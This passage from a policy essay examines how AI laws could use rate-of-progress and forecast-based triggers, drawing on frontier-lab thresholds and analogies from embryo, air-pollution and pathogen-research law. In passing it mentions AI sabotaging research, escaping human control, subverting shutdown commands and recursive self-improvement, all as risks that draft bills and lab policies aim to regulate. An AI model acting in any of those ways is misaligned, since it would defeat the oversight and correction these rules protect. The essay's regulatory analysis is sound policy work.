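Scores on a saturated benchmark are near the maximum and can hardly rise, so real acceleration may look like a slowdown. Taking more readings does not remove this bias. Anthropic no longer relies on its automated research tests for its decision because recent models have beaten the highest human scores on many of them. Harder tests solve this problem, but their results can't be compared with earlier ones unless the tester also runs the older models on them. New time-horizon tests are expensive because skilled people must first spend days or weeks on each task to measure how long it takes.

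The choice of baseline can decide whether a trigger fires. Against the old seven-month doubling time, today's four months is 1.75 times as fast, so a rule set at twice the baseline would not have fired. If a regulator reset the baseline to four months, the rule would fire only when horizons doubled every two months. A baseline that moves with recent progress has the same weakness as a frontier-relative threshold, because several years of rapid progress would become the standard for judging later years. A fixed baseline avoids this, but the comparison becomes less reliable as the tests change.

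Anthropic's baseline also depends on what would have happened without AI. Suppose effective compute used to rise ninefold a year, but ideas are getting harder to find, so human researchers alone would now achieve only a threefold rise. If AI brings the total back to ninefold, it has doubled the rate of progress humans would achieve alone, yet the trend line stays straight. In its July revision, Anthropic decided that this case would not cross the threshold, because the slowdown from other causes might continue to offset AI's gains. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

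That decision makes sense if the only concern is runaway speed. But some of the duties attached to the threshold, such as checking AI-written research for sabotage, become important when AI does most of the research, however fast the field is moving. A law could give those duties a separate trigger based on the share of research that AI does.

Frequent rewording is another problem. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change a threshold if its model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Anthropic records its changes publicly and made the July revision before announcing any crossing, which is better than reinterpreting the rule afterwards. But the company still writes the definition, holds the unpublished data and decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

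### Whose speed counts

One training run adds only one point to a trend, so a rate trigger is hard to apply to a single run. It has to apply to a company or the whole field, and both choices can impose duties on the wrong developers. A company two years behind the leaders could set off a company-level trigger if it doubled its pace by adopting published methods. Under a rule for the whole field, a small developer would face new duties because of a competitor's advances. Lawmakers could reduce the second problem by using a compute threshold to decide which developers are covered and the rate trigger to decide when their extra duties begin.

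Public data may also miss the acceleration. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was using a model internally that appeared more powerful than its best public one. If companies keep their strongest models for their own research, an index of released models will show any speed-up late.

This model also shows how much the apparent speed of progress depends on the measure. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 was only 1.5 index points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. On a test of diagnosing research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic considers 85% the level at which a model might fully replace its researchers. A regulator using only the index would have seen little sign of this large step towards automation.

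### A warning that arrives late

If the pace of progress doubled, so that horizons doubled every 3.5 months, it would take about ten months for two readings with the same errors as before to show the change. By then the field would have made about 20 months of progress at the old pace. OpenAI's threshold has a similar delay. If "several months" means three, the field would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the condition was met.

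According to the August risk report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic regards a doubling in the pace of progress as a potential early warning. The outcome it fears most is a feedback loop that raises effective compute by a factor of 10³ to 10¹⁰ within a year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, the lower end of that range requires only 3.1 times the normal pace. That is fairly close to a doubling, so a fast feedback loop could reach the dangerous range before anyone had confirmed the doubling. OpenAI's rate of five times the normal pace is already inside the range.

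Anthropic's wording partly allows for this, because the company can act on acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has observed. But forecasts of acceleration have the same weaknesses as other capability forecasts, and the company making them would also bear the burden of acting on them.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* recommends that OpenAI replace the speed test with a fixed line and halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months. This is a level trigger, which is much less sensitive to noise than a rate trigger. Two months is about 330 working hours, so a 12-hour horizon would have to grow roughly 28-fold, which would take about 19 months if it doubled every four months. A factor-of-two error in the measured horizon would make the halt only about four months early or late. The drawbacks are that someone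 has to build and time tasks that take people two months, and that nobody knows whether two months is the right length, a question that a rate trigger avoids.

### Proposals for law

Political interest in the pace of automated research grew during 2026. MINT Lab's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) describes "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. When the letter appeared, 1,134 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An international agreement to pace development would need a rate trigger or an equivalent, since governments cannot enforce a pace without a way to measure it.

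Anthropic has also called for a way to coordinate and verify a slowdown if AI systems begin improving themselves faster than society can manage. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, the company said this would require participation from several leading developers, trusted oversight, and clear rules for what starts or ends a pause.

Yet Anthropic's proposals for legislation did not use speed to define who should be covered. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It suggests that a capability threshold might make sense later. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act also use compute or cost to decide which models they cover. Leaving speed out of a law's scope is sensible, because a company cannot know in advance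 when the whole field will speed up.

A statute could use a rate trigger for a narrower purpose, such as requiring covered developers to report monthly instead of twice a year and to share their internal measurements with an independent body. The body would estimate the trend from public and internal models. As with forecasts for a single run, extra reporting would require only a fairly low probability that progress had exceeded the stated pace, but a pause would require stronger evidence, such as agreement between several measures.

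A rule that did require a pause would also need a separate test for ending it, such as requiring developers to show that they could detect sabotage in research done by AI. A pause brings measured progress close to zero, so a trigger based only on speed would switch off as soon as the pause took effect, even though the models and research methods that caused the acceleration would still exist.

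## How other laws regulate a thing for what it will become

Laws imposed duties based on forecasts before AI regulation existed. Australian law treats some laboratory structures as human embryos because of how far they could develop. Under the US Clean Air Act, a company may need a permit for a factory because of what the factory could emit once it is running. US funding rules restrict experiments that are likely to make a pathogen more dangerous. None of these rules covers AI training, so any comparison with training runs is an inference from how they work.

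| | Embryo models (Australia) | Air pollution (US) | Pathogen research (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future event | A structure reaches the stage at which the body's main axis appears | A plant emits more than a set number of tons in a year | An experiment has one of seven listed outcomes, such as a more transmissible virus |
| Who forecasts first | The researcher | The plant's owner | The lead researcher |
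| Who can disagree | A national licensing committee | State and federal regulators, and the courts | The institution, the funding agency and an independent review body |

### Embryos without a fertilisation date

The UK and several other countries apply the 14-day rule, which bars researchers from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the body's future head-to-tail axis, appears around that time. A laboratory only has to record the date of fertilisation and count the days, so the rule requires no forecast.

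Counting days doesn't work for embryo models, which are clusters of human stem cells that organise themselves and imitate parts of early development. Scientists have grown them since 2021. Nobody fertilises an egg to make one, so there is no first day to count from, and a model may develop at a different pace from an embryo. *Advocating distinct regulatory paths for embryos and embryo-like structures* (Cave, 2025) reports that in the UK and some other countries, embryo laws generally don't cover these models and no other law was written for them.

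Australia's Research Involving Human Embryos Act 2002 defines some embryos by their potential, according to *Commonwealth and state legislation*, a guide from the country's medical research council, the NHMRC. An entity that results from fertilisation is an embryo from its first cell division. An entity that arises in any other way is an embryo if it has a human genome, has begun organised development and has the potential to reach or pass the primitive streak stage. Anyone who creates or uses an embryo without a licence breaks the law.

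The endpoint is the primitive streak, a stage about two weeks into development, which is much easier to forecast than a birth. A scientist needs a licence for any structure that could reach that stage, even if they intend to destroy it on day five. By contrast, California's SB 53 depends on how much compute a developer intends to use.

The definition has covered something new at least once without an amendment. In 2021, researchers turned ordinary human body cells into "iBlastoids", which closely resemble the hollow ball of cells that an embryo forms in its first week. The following year, Australia's Embryo Research Licensing Committee issued a licence to create and use them.

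But the definition doesn't specify how likely the development must be, or under what conditions. A structure might get that far once in a thousand attempts, or only with a culture method that nobody has invented yet. The committee has published a flowchart showing how it decides, and the council urges researchers to ask before they start. A researcher who wrongly decides that no licence is necessary risks prosecution.

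### Testing potential without the decisive experiment

Researchers need indirect evidence of how far an embryo model can develop. Letting the model keep developing could create the entity that the law restricts, and there is international agreement against transferring one to a womb.

Rivron and colleagues proposed two tests for embryo models in 2023. One compares a model's development in the laboratory with that of real embryos, to see whether it reaches the same stages reliably and accurately. In the other, scientists make the equivalent model from animal cells, transfer it to a surrogate mother and see whether it produces living, fertile offspring. If models passed such tests, Rivron and colleagues would consider giving the human versions protection similar to an embryo's.

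Neither test is conclusive. A model can match an embryo on every feature that scientists measure and still lack something it needs later. Animal development also differs from human development. A model's failure to develop is also hard to interpret. Cave reports that the more complete models have so far stopped developing and deteriorated after a few days, but this could reflect the conditions in the dish as well as a limit in the model. If the conditions contribute, a better culture method could give the same kind of structure more potential.

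Legislators can also rule out the defence that the regulated thing would have failed to develop. Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002* makes it an offence to place a cloned human embryo in a body, and has a section headed "No defence that human embryo clone could not survive". Prosecutors therefore don't have to argue over whether the embryo could have survived, which nobody could settle by experiment.

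Unlike Rivron and colleagues, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, recommended in November 2024 that embryo models be regulated separately from embryos, even if they become too similar to embryos to count as models. Cave, who chaired the working group, argues in BioNews that embryos and close copies may share features that matter morally, and that the law should treat those features consistently but can do so without putting both in one category. Cave compares them to natural and synthetic diamonds, which can look identical but come under different rules.

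A separate regime for embryo models has the practical advantage of depending less on identifying when a model becomes equivalent to an embryo, which Cave considers hard to predict and define. Rules designed for models can apply from the start and become stricter as the science advances, whereas a single tipping point leaves a model with few restrictions until someone decides that it has passed that point.

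AI testers face a similar constraint, since they can't let people build a biological weapon to check whether a model would help them. They can test parts of the task, or study smaller models trained with the same methods, which serve roughly the same purpose as the animal experiments. Embryologists have one large advantage, because they can compare an embryo model with a real embryo at the same stage.

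### Potential to emit and enforceable caps

The Clean Air Act's New Source Review program requires a company to get a permit before it builds a major source of air pollution. The permit usually requires the best available pollution controls, which can be very expensive. In Michigan, a plant is a major source if it emits, or has "the potential to emit", 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, according to the 2025 ruling in *United States of America v. EES Coke Battery, LLC* (FindLaw).

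Potential to emit is the most that a plant could release in a year, given its design and any enforceable limits on its operation. Without such limits, the calculation is

potential to emit = hourly emissions at full capacity × 8,760 hours

A boiler that releases 30 pounds an hour could emit 262,800 pounds, or about 131 tons, if it ran all year. Those potential emissions would make the plant a major source even if the owner planned to run the boiler only half the time, because the plan is not enforceable. If the owner accepts a binding permit condition that limits the boiler to 6,000 hours a year, its potential emissions fall to 90 tons, which is below the major-source threshold.

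An AI law could treat reserved chips in the same way. A reservation of 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days can deliver about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Under a rule based on potential, a developer with that reservation would be above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP regardless of the total it declared, unless it accepted an enforceable cap on the run. The regulator would no longer have to prove what the developer intended. The drawback is that many firms with no plan for a large run would have to accept a cap or register, because chips have more uses than boilers do, including serving customers and running experiments.

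### Forecasting a change to an existing plant

An older plant needs a permit when its owner makes a "major modification", meaning a change that significantly increases emissions. If the change involves new equipment, the calculation uses that equipment's full potential to emit. For existing equipment, which has an operating record, the owner may forecast actual emissions instead. The increase is

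I = P − X − B

where P is the highest annual emissions the owner expects in the five years after the project, or ten if the project adds capacity and could lead to a significant increase. B is the average annual rate over a two-year baseline period. X is the part of the future emissions that the unit could already have produced during the baseline period and that has nothing to do with the project. Growth in customer demand is the usual example, so lawyers call X the demand growth exclusion. The owner needs a permit if I reaches a set figure, which is 40 tons a year for sulfur dioxide and for nitrogen oxides.

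The owner makes this forecast without asking for approval. It must consider all relevant information, including its own highest business projections and what it has told other regulators. If there is a reasonable possibility that emissions will rise significantly despite the forecast, it must also keep records and, in some cases, monitor emissions for five or ten years. A project that does cause a significant increase counts as a major modification "regardless of any such preconstruction projections".

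### The DTE case

In 2010 DTE Energy overhauled a unit of its coal-fired power plant in Monroe, Michigan. The work took 83 days and cost $65 million, according to Justia's *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (2013), a summary of the first appeal. DTE forecast that annual emissions would rise by 4,096 tons of nitrogen oxides and 3,701 tons of sulfur dioxide, each roughly a hundred times the increase that requires a permit. It then attributed both increases entirely to demand growth, which reduced the forecast increase to zero. DTE sent this calculation to the state the day before work began.

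The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued within months. The trial judge dismissed the case as premature because emissions hadn't risen. In 2013 a divided federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, reversed and held that the agency could challenge a forecast that broke the forecasting rules. The majority also warned that if officials could second-guess every forecast, owners would in effect need approval in advance. The trial judge relied on that warning to rule for DTE a second time.

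In *USA v. DTE Energy Co* (2017), the Sixth Circuit reversed again, and each of the three judges wrote separately. Judge Daughtrey found that DTE had given no facts to support its exclusion. The unit had already been running whenever it could, but breakdowns kept it idle almost 20% of the time. The overhaul would let it run at least 12 more days a year, so some of the extra pollution would come from the project. The EPA's rerun of DTE's own computer model showed that the company should have predicted a fall in demand.

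Judge Rogers dissented because DTE had followed the basic steps for forecasting, and he thought requiring anything more would amount to prior approval. Judge Batchelder agreed with much of his reasoning but voted against DTE because the 2013 decision was binding. The Sixth Circuit therefore established that a regulator can challenge a forecast before actual emissions are known, and even after they have failed to rise. It didn't decide how closely the regulator may examine the forecaster's judgement. Earthjustice, which represented the Sierra Club, reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

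Emissions in 2011 and 2012 were a poor test of the original forecast. They were below the baseline, as DTE's supporters could point out, but soon after the EPA sued, the trial judge had ordered DTE not to use the unit more than it had before the overhaul. The same difficulty would arise with AI if a developer shortened a training run after a regulator challenged its forecast, because nobody could tell from the finished model whose forecast was better.

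### Waiting for the results

The EPA has since chosen not to use most of the power it won. In *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements* (2017), Pruitt, then head of the agency, announced that it would not second-guess a forecast that followed the required procedure unless it contained a clear error, and would not bring new cases like DTE's unless actual emissions rose significantly. The Biden administration withdrew this policy in 2022, and Zeldin restored it on 15 September 2025 in *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test*. According to Morgan Lewis' *EPA Plans to Restore Policy Preventing 'Second Guessing' of Emissions Estimates* (2025), he had announced his plan to restore it at a White House meeting on AI, as part of an effort to speed up data-centre construction.

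The policy also lets an owner count its own intention to manage emissions after the project. *Recent New Source Review Guidance Updates*, by the consultancy ALL4, explains that a plant can then avoid review without accepting a limit in its permit. The main strength of potential to emit is that only an enforceable promise lowers the figure, and the policy gives this up. However, an enforcement policy doesn't change the regulations or overturn the Sixth Circuit's decisions, and a later administration could withdraw it again.

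A case against EES Coke, a DTE subsidiary, shows how enforcement works when a regulator waits for results. Making coke, a fuel for steelmaking, also produces a gas that releases sulfur dioxide when burned. In 2014 the company asked Michigan to remove a permit limit on how much of this gas it could burn in its ovens. It forecast that the change would not be a major modification, and the state approved the request. In 2016 its neighbour, U.S. Steel, unexpectedly began taking less of the gas, which left EES Coke with more to burn.

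The EPA issued a notice of violation in 2020 and sued in 2022, and in August 2025 the court found EES Coke liable. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026) imposed a penalty of $100,000,001, ordered the defendants to obtain the missing permits and required $20 million for local air-quality projects. It also held three parent companies liable because they controlled the plant and EES Coke had no employees. In July the judge refused to pause the order, according to News From The States' *Judge denies DTE bid to pause Clean Air Act order* (2026).

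The penalty exceeded the roughly $70 million that the U.S. Department of Justice said the defendants had saved by not complying. Penalties of that size give owners a reason to forecast honestly even if nobody checks the forecast at the time. But more than eleven years passed between the permit and the judgment. A power plant or coke works can still install pollution controls after such a delay, but a developer can't recover stolen model parameters by paying a fine. An AI regulator would therefore need the power to challenge a forecast early when a duty is meant to prevent theft or a dangerous release.

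How much an owner can build before getting a permit also matters. In May 2026 the EPA (2026) proposed a new definition of when construction begins. Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026) reports that it would cover only the parts of a site that emit pollution. Owners could build the rest first and decide for themselves how much "economic risk they are willing to bear" if the agency later refused the permit. An owner that has already spent most of the money will press harder for approval, and an AI regulator would face similar pressure if developers could start large runs while it reviewed their plans.

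### Experiments "reasonably anticipated" to be dangerous

US policy on pathogen research long relied on what scientists could foresee. The 2014 policy, quoted in the University of Pennsylvania's *Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences DURC*, covered research that "based on current understanding can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The test was what an informed person would expect, so researchers weren't exempt because they had good intentions, or in breach because of an unforeseeable result.

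Guidance from 2017 added a review of pathogens likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent. A 2024 policy widened that review to experiments "reasonably anticipated" to create a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, according to COGR, an association of research institutions. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 overrode the 2024 policy and suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" work. Harvard Medical School told its researchers to expect a replacement policy by September 2025, but it did not come until 20 July 2026.

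The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces "reasonably anticipated" with levels of likelihood. It lists seven outcomes, including a more transmissible agent, resistance to treatment and the recreation of an extinct pathogen. The government will not fund an experiment that seeks or achieves one of these, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one, if it could seriously harm society. An experiment that "could potentially" have such an outcome may go ahead after independent review. The policy defines "has the potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts consider non-trivial, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

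This is the same idea as using one AI forecast to trigger a short notice at a low probability and a delay at a higher one. But the policy sets no percentages, so two experts could agree on the odds and still disagree about whether a risk is "substantial". RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt a transparent framework with defined criteria. The earlier approach relied more on lists, which are easier to apply but can miss an organism that nobody has made yet. The US rule on new chemicals avoids that problem by listing known substances and covering any substance not on the list.

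The lead researcher makes the first forecast and must sign it, even when forecasting that the experiment isn't dangerous. The institution certifies the application, and the funding agency looks for risks that the researcher missed. If the project might be dangerous, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps to assess it and plan safeguards. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to 25% of the negative forecasts each year. If a negative forecast is false, the researcher and the institution can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

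Researchers must also keep the forecast up to date. If an ongoing experiment may meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop at once and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The ban and the review apply only to federally funded work. Extending the ban to everyone would require legislation, according to the policy.

Signed negative forecasts would be easy to copy in AI law. In the EU, a provider that expects to finish just below the compute threshold sends no notice, so the European Commission may never learn that it made a forecast. A law could instead require a developer planning a run above, say, half the threshold to sign a short statement explaining why it expects to stay below the threshold. The regulator could audit a random sample of these statements by comparing them with chip reservations and, later, with the finished run. If it audited a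 quarter of the statements each year, a developer that signed one false statement a year would have about a 32% chance of avoiding an audit for four years (0.75⁴).

The new policy is too recent to show whether its forecasts are accurate, but the change of standard has already delayed research. In a notice dated 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH, the main US funder of medical research, kept all work it had flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until it issued its own requirements. Some of those projects had by then been waiting for more than a year, and their researchers still didn't know whether the new policy covered their work.

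## Whether a trajectory trigger can work when capability has no fixed endpoint

A rule based on potential applies to a thing because of what it may become. Scientists already knew how an embryo develops, so Australian legislators only had to pick a stage in that development. AI has no known final state, because developers can keep improving models or replacing them with better ones. Lawmakers therefore have to choose a point on an open-ended scale. They also need a time limit, because without one a trajectory trigger can eventually cover almost every developer who keeps working on AI.

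### Why the horizon decides who qualifies

A forecasting rule can apply a duty when the chance that a model crosses a line, c\*, is greater than p. For a series of models, each building on the last, that chance depends on how far ahead the forecaster looks. If T is the time until the series first crosses the line and H is the horizon, the duty applies when

P(T ≤ H) > p

A longer horizon can never lower this probability, since a series that crosses within three years has also crossed within five. Let h₁ be the chance of crossing in the first year, h₂ the chance of crossing in the second year if it didn't happen in the first, and so on. Then

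P(T ≤ H) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_H)

If the yearly chance of crossing never falls below some fixed value h above zero, the chance of not crossing in H years is at most (1 − h)ᴴ. This bound shrinks towards zero as H grows, so the chance of crossing approaches one.

The table shows this for three hypothetical developers. The fast developer has a 30% chance of crossing each year and the slow one 5%. The stalling developer starts at 4%, and its chance halves every year.

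| Horizon | Fast developer | Slow developer | Stalling developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 5% | 4% |
| 3 years | 66% | 14% | 7% |
| 5 years | 83% | 23% | 8% |
| 10 years | 97% | 40% | 8% |
| 20 years | more than 99% | 64% | 8% |

If p is 10%, a one-year horizon covers only the fast developer. A three-year horizon also covers the slow one, although its chance of crossing is much lower. An eleven-year horizon would cover even a developer with a 1% chance of crossing each year. Raising p to 50% only delays the problem, because a 14-year horizon would still cover the slow developer.

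Better training methods make this realistic even for developers with small budgets, because the compute needed to match today's best models keeps falling.

### What the argument assumes, and what a plateau would change

The argument holds only if development continues, the legal threshold stays where it is, and the law treats later models as part of the same series. Development may stop because the developer runs out of money or electricity, or because a government halts it. A model that nobody updates can become more capable only through better tools and better use.

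Capability must also keep rising until it passes the line. As the horizon grows, the chance of crossing approaches the chance that the series will ever cross. If there is a 20% chance that progress stops for good below the line, the limit is 80%. That is still far above a p of 10%, so the rule can stop being selective even when it is uncertain whether capability will cross the line.

A plateau in one training method wouldn't be enough to restore a fixed endpoint for capability. Caputo uses "pretraining frontier" to mean the limit of what developers can achieve by scaling up pre-training alone, and cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text. Leading models at the time trained on about 15 trillion. But developers were already finding other ways to increase capability, such as reasoning.

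A general plateau below the line would change the outcome, because every developer would resemble the stalling one in the table and the rule would keep excluding most of them however far ahead the forecaster looked. If capability levelled off above the line, developers that kept going would still cross it, but lawmakers would gain a known end state against which to judge each model's progress.

### How far back the duty reaches

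If a model needs regulation because it may cross the capability threshold, the same reasoning applies to the training run that may produce it, the trial runs and dataset behind that run, the order for its chips, and the lease on the building that will house them. The definition of a trajectory trigger must therefore specify the earliest step it covers, as well as how far ahead capability is projected.

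A probability rule with a fixed horizon limits this regress by itself. Suppose a large training run has a 30% chance of crossing the line within the horizon, and an order for chips has a 60% chance of leading to such a run. Ignoring other routes, the order has an 18% chance of leading to a crossing. If half of all leases lead to such an order, a lease has a 9% chance. A rule that sets p at 10% would cover the order but not the lease.

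With no time limit on the prediction, each of these chances also rises, because a company that leases a building and orders no chips this year may order them in three years. If each of the three steps eventually has a 90% chance of leading to the next, the lease has a 73% chance of leading to the final outcome, and the regress continues to whatever came before the lease.

Most drafters limit how far back a trigger reaches by naming a first step. The European Commission starts at the large pre-training run, which comes after any smaller experimental runs. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers developers from an earlier point. Its definition includes "taking steps to initiate a training run", which might extend to booking chips.

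ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British draft written by a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, goes much further back. It would make designated suppliers of computing power keep a register of customers, amounts and known purposes. Developers would have to filter their training data to avoid improving four listed skills, including cyberattack and manipulation. They would also have to manage other abilities that are "reasonably liable to produce transferable gains" in those skills. Programming ability would almost certainly count, since it helps with cyberattacks, and the general reasoning that supports programming might count too. The phrase doesn't limit how many steps back from the listed skills a regulator could go.

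An arbitrary starting point does little harm when the duty is to file a notice. It matters much more in the British draft, where developing superintelligence or facilitating its development could lead to life imprisonment.

### Training without a clear end

The other end of the process is also hard to locate. Most current models stop learning once their developer releases them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that a model taught something new often gets worse at what it could already do, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Predictions differ on when models will be able to keep learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, while Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution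 in 2026.

Developers can get some of the same effect by retraining often. *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, updates its own model. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into reward signals and adjusts all the model's parameters. It then tests the new version for serious regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. An outside assessment that took 30 days could be up to 144 cycles out of date by the time it finished.

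Frequent updates also make it hard to say when a model crossed a compute threshold. Suppose training a model with 100 billion parameters has used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP so far, and each update trains it on another 2 billion tokens.

The usual estimate is that each cycle adds 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. At four cycles a day, the total would pass the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about seven months, and the update that crossed it would look like all the others.

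The EU's notice rule has an open horizon for the same reason. Cumulative compute can only rise, so a provider that keeps training a model will eventually meet any threshold, whether or not the model improves much. The words "it becomes known" don't limit how far ahead the crossing may be. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that receives another 10²³ FLOP a year would reach the 10²⁵ threshold in 90 years. No official would expect a notice that early, but the wording doesn't settle whether five years is too far ahead.

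Capability can also grow after the original developer stops training. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason for longer or make many attempts. Other companies can change the model too. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions that quickly and materially changed what open models could do, using far less than a third of the original compute. A forecast that ends with the developer's last planned training step would miss both kinds of gain.

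### Superintelligence as a legal endpoint

Some legislators have tried to supply an endpoint by defining superintelligence. The U.S. Senate bill defines it as an AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds human performance in most domains, and could modify itself in ways that might escape human control.

The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. If superintelligence "seems likely to arise", the programme would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. The bill gives no probability or date for this condition, so anyone who expected progress to continue could have said it was met on the day the senators introduced the bill. The vagueness does limited damage because this duty falls on officials and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

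A vague endpoint is a bigger problem in a ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their planned bill, gives two alternative definitions. One covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and the other covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. "A broad range" is easier to satisfy than "most", and a prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would also ban systems that can subvert shutdown commands, whereas the summary would have a new agency supervise the removal of that ability. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the sponsors had not yet released the full text.

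Both American definitions include AI that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the listed abilities. They therefore test a model's potential, but limit the effort needed to reach it instead of the time. The word "easily" is essential because a developer can turn almost any model into a much stronger one with enough work, but neither definition specifies how much work is too much.

ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. This definition is closer to the harm that worries legislators than a comparison with human performance is, but nobody can safely run the test that would settle whether a system meets it. ControlAI has also promoted a different definition, in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*,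 based on compromising national security, escaping oversight and upsetting international stability.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills rarely become law. The government would not support the bill but was considering narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In January a minister, Baroness Lloyd, had told the House of Lords that people were still debating what superintelligence means and whether it is achievable (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Forecasts of progress towards it are weak as a result, since forecasters have no past example to check them against.

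### The case for a stipulated line

One could reply that the law never needed a natural endpoint. Legislators set the age of adulthood and the speed limit, and neither matches a boundary in nature. Even the embryo rule's use of the primitive streak is a choice, because biology doesn't determine which stage should matter. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook for people who draft and interpret legislation, takes a similar view of how to define AI. It assumes that no single definition is correct and treats each as a choice that depends on context and has legal consequences.

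Air-pollution law is good evidence for this reply. A plant's total emissions have no endpoint, and they will pass any fixed amount if the plant runs for long enough. But Congress set the threshold in tons per year, so the rule separates large plants from small ones instead of eventually covering every plant.

The reply refutes the claim that a trajectory trigger needs a natural endpoint. A rule can work if it states a line, a horizon and a probability, as the one-year row of the table shows. But the reply doesn't justify phrases such as "seems likely to arise", which leave out the horizon.

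Stipulating a line still has a drawback in AI that it doesn't have for embryos. The primitive streak will appear at the same stage of development in twenty years, but a capability that only the best models can reach today may be ordinary in three. Once nearly every new model is likely to cross the line within a year, the forecast no longer helps the regulator choose among them. A projection trigger with a fixed line is therefore most useful when models first approach it. After that, lawmakers need to move the line or accept that the duty applies to nearly every new model.

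### A horizon tied to the developer's plan

Lawmakers could set the forecast horizon at the end of the developer's declared project. The regulator would then have a definite run to examine and could compare the forecast with the result. This would also limit the regress, since a company with no declared project would have nothing to forecast.

The weakness is that the developer chooses the horizon. The fast developer in the table has a 30% chance of crossing in a year. If it declares four successive three-month projects and the risk is spread evenly, each has a chance of about 8.5%. None would trigger a duty set at 10%, although the combined chance is still 30%. A minimum horizon of twelve months, restarting with each new declaration, would prevent this. The forecast would then have to include work that the developer expects to do but hasn't formally approved.

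*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) identifies scheduled retraining as a technique that developers can specify in advance in a regulatory change-control plan, because it happens at predictable times and they can test the model on the same schedule. US medical regulators already accept such plans for software. An AI developer could declare how often it will retrain, on what data and within what limits, and make a new forecast before exceeding those limits. But an approved update could still produce an unexpected ability, because the plan limits only how the model is retrained.

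### A named dangerous capability

A waypoint is a chosen point on a capability scale with no fixed end, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. Lawmakers can justify choosing that point without knowing where AI development ends. If every developer eventually reaches it, they will all have models with that dangerous ability, so the risk at least justifies covering them all.

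The waypoint has to specify a level of ability as well as a subject. ControlAI's draft names four skills because greater proficiency in them indicates "proximity" to superintelligence. But the duty depends on a "material improvement", defined as an increase that an expert would consider meaningful. As long as models keep getting better at programming, almost every new one could show such an improvement in cyberattack skill. The draft also presumes that a developer whose work led to the improvement ran a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping others to do so. The lack of a fixed endpoint is therefore still a problem, and the draft attaches criminal penalties.

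A list of waypoints also misses dangers that nobody has named. The draft would let ministers add skills with Parliament's approval and require them to review their reasoning about the threats at least every six months. Six months is quick for a government, but neither measure helps until someone has recognised the new danger. The horizon is still necessary, because a duty that applied whenever a model might someday help with a weapon would cover nearly every developer years before the risk was close.

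### A line relative to the frontier

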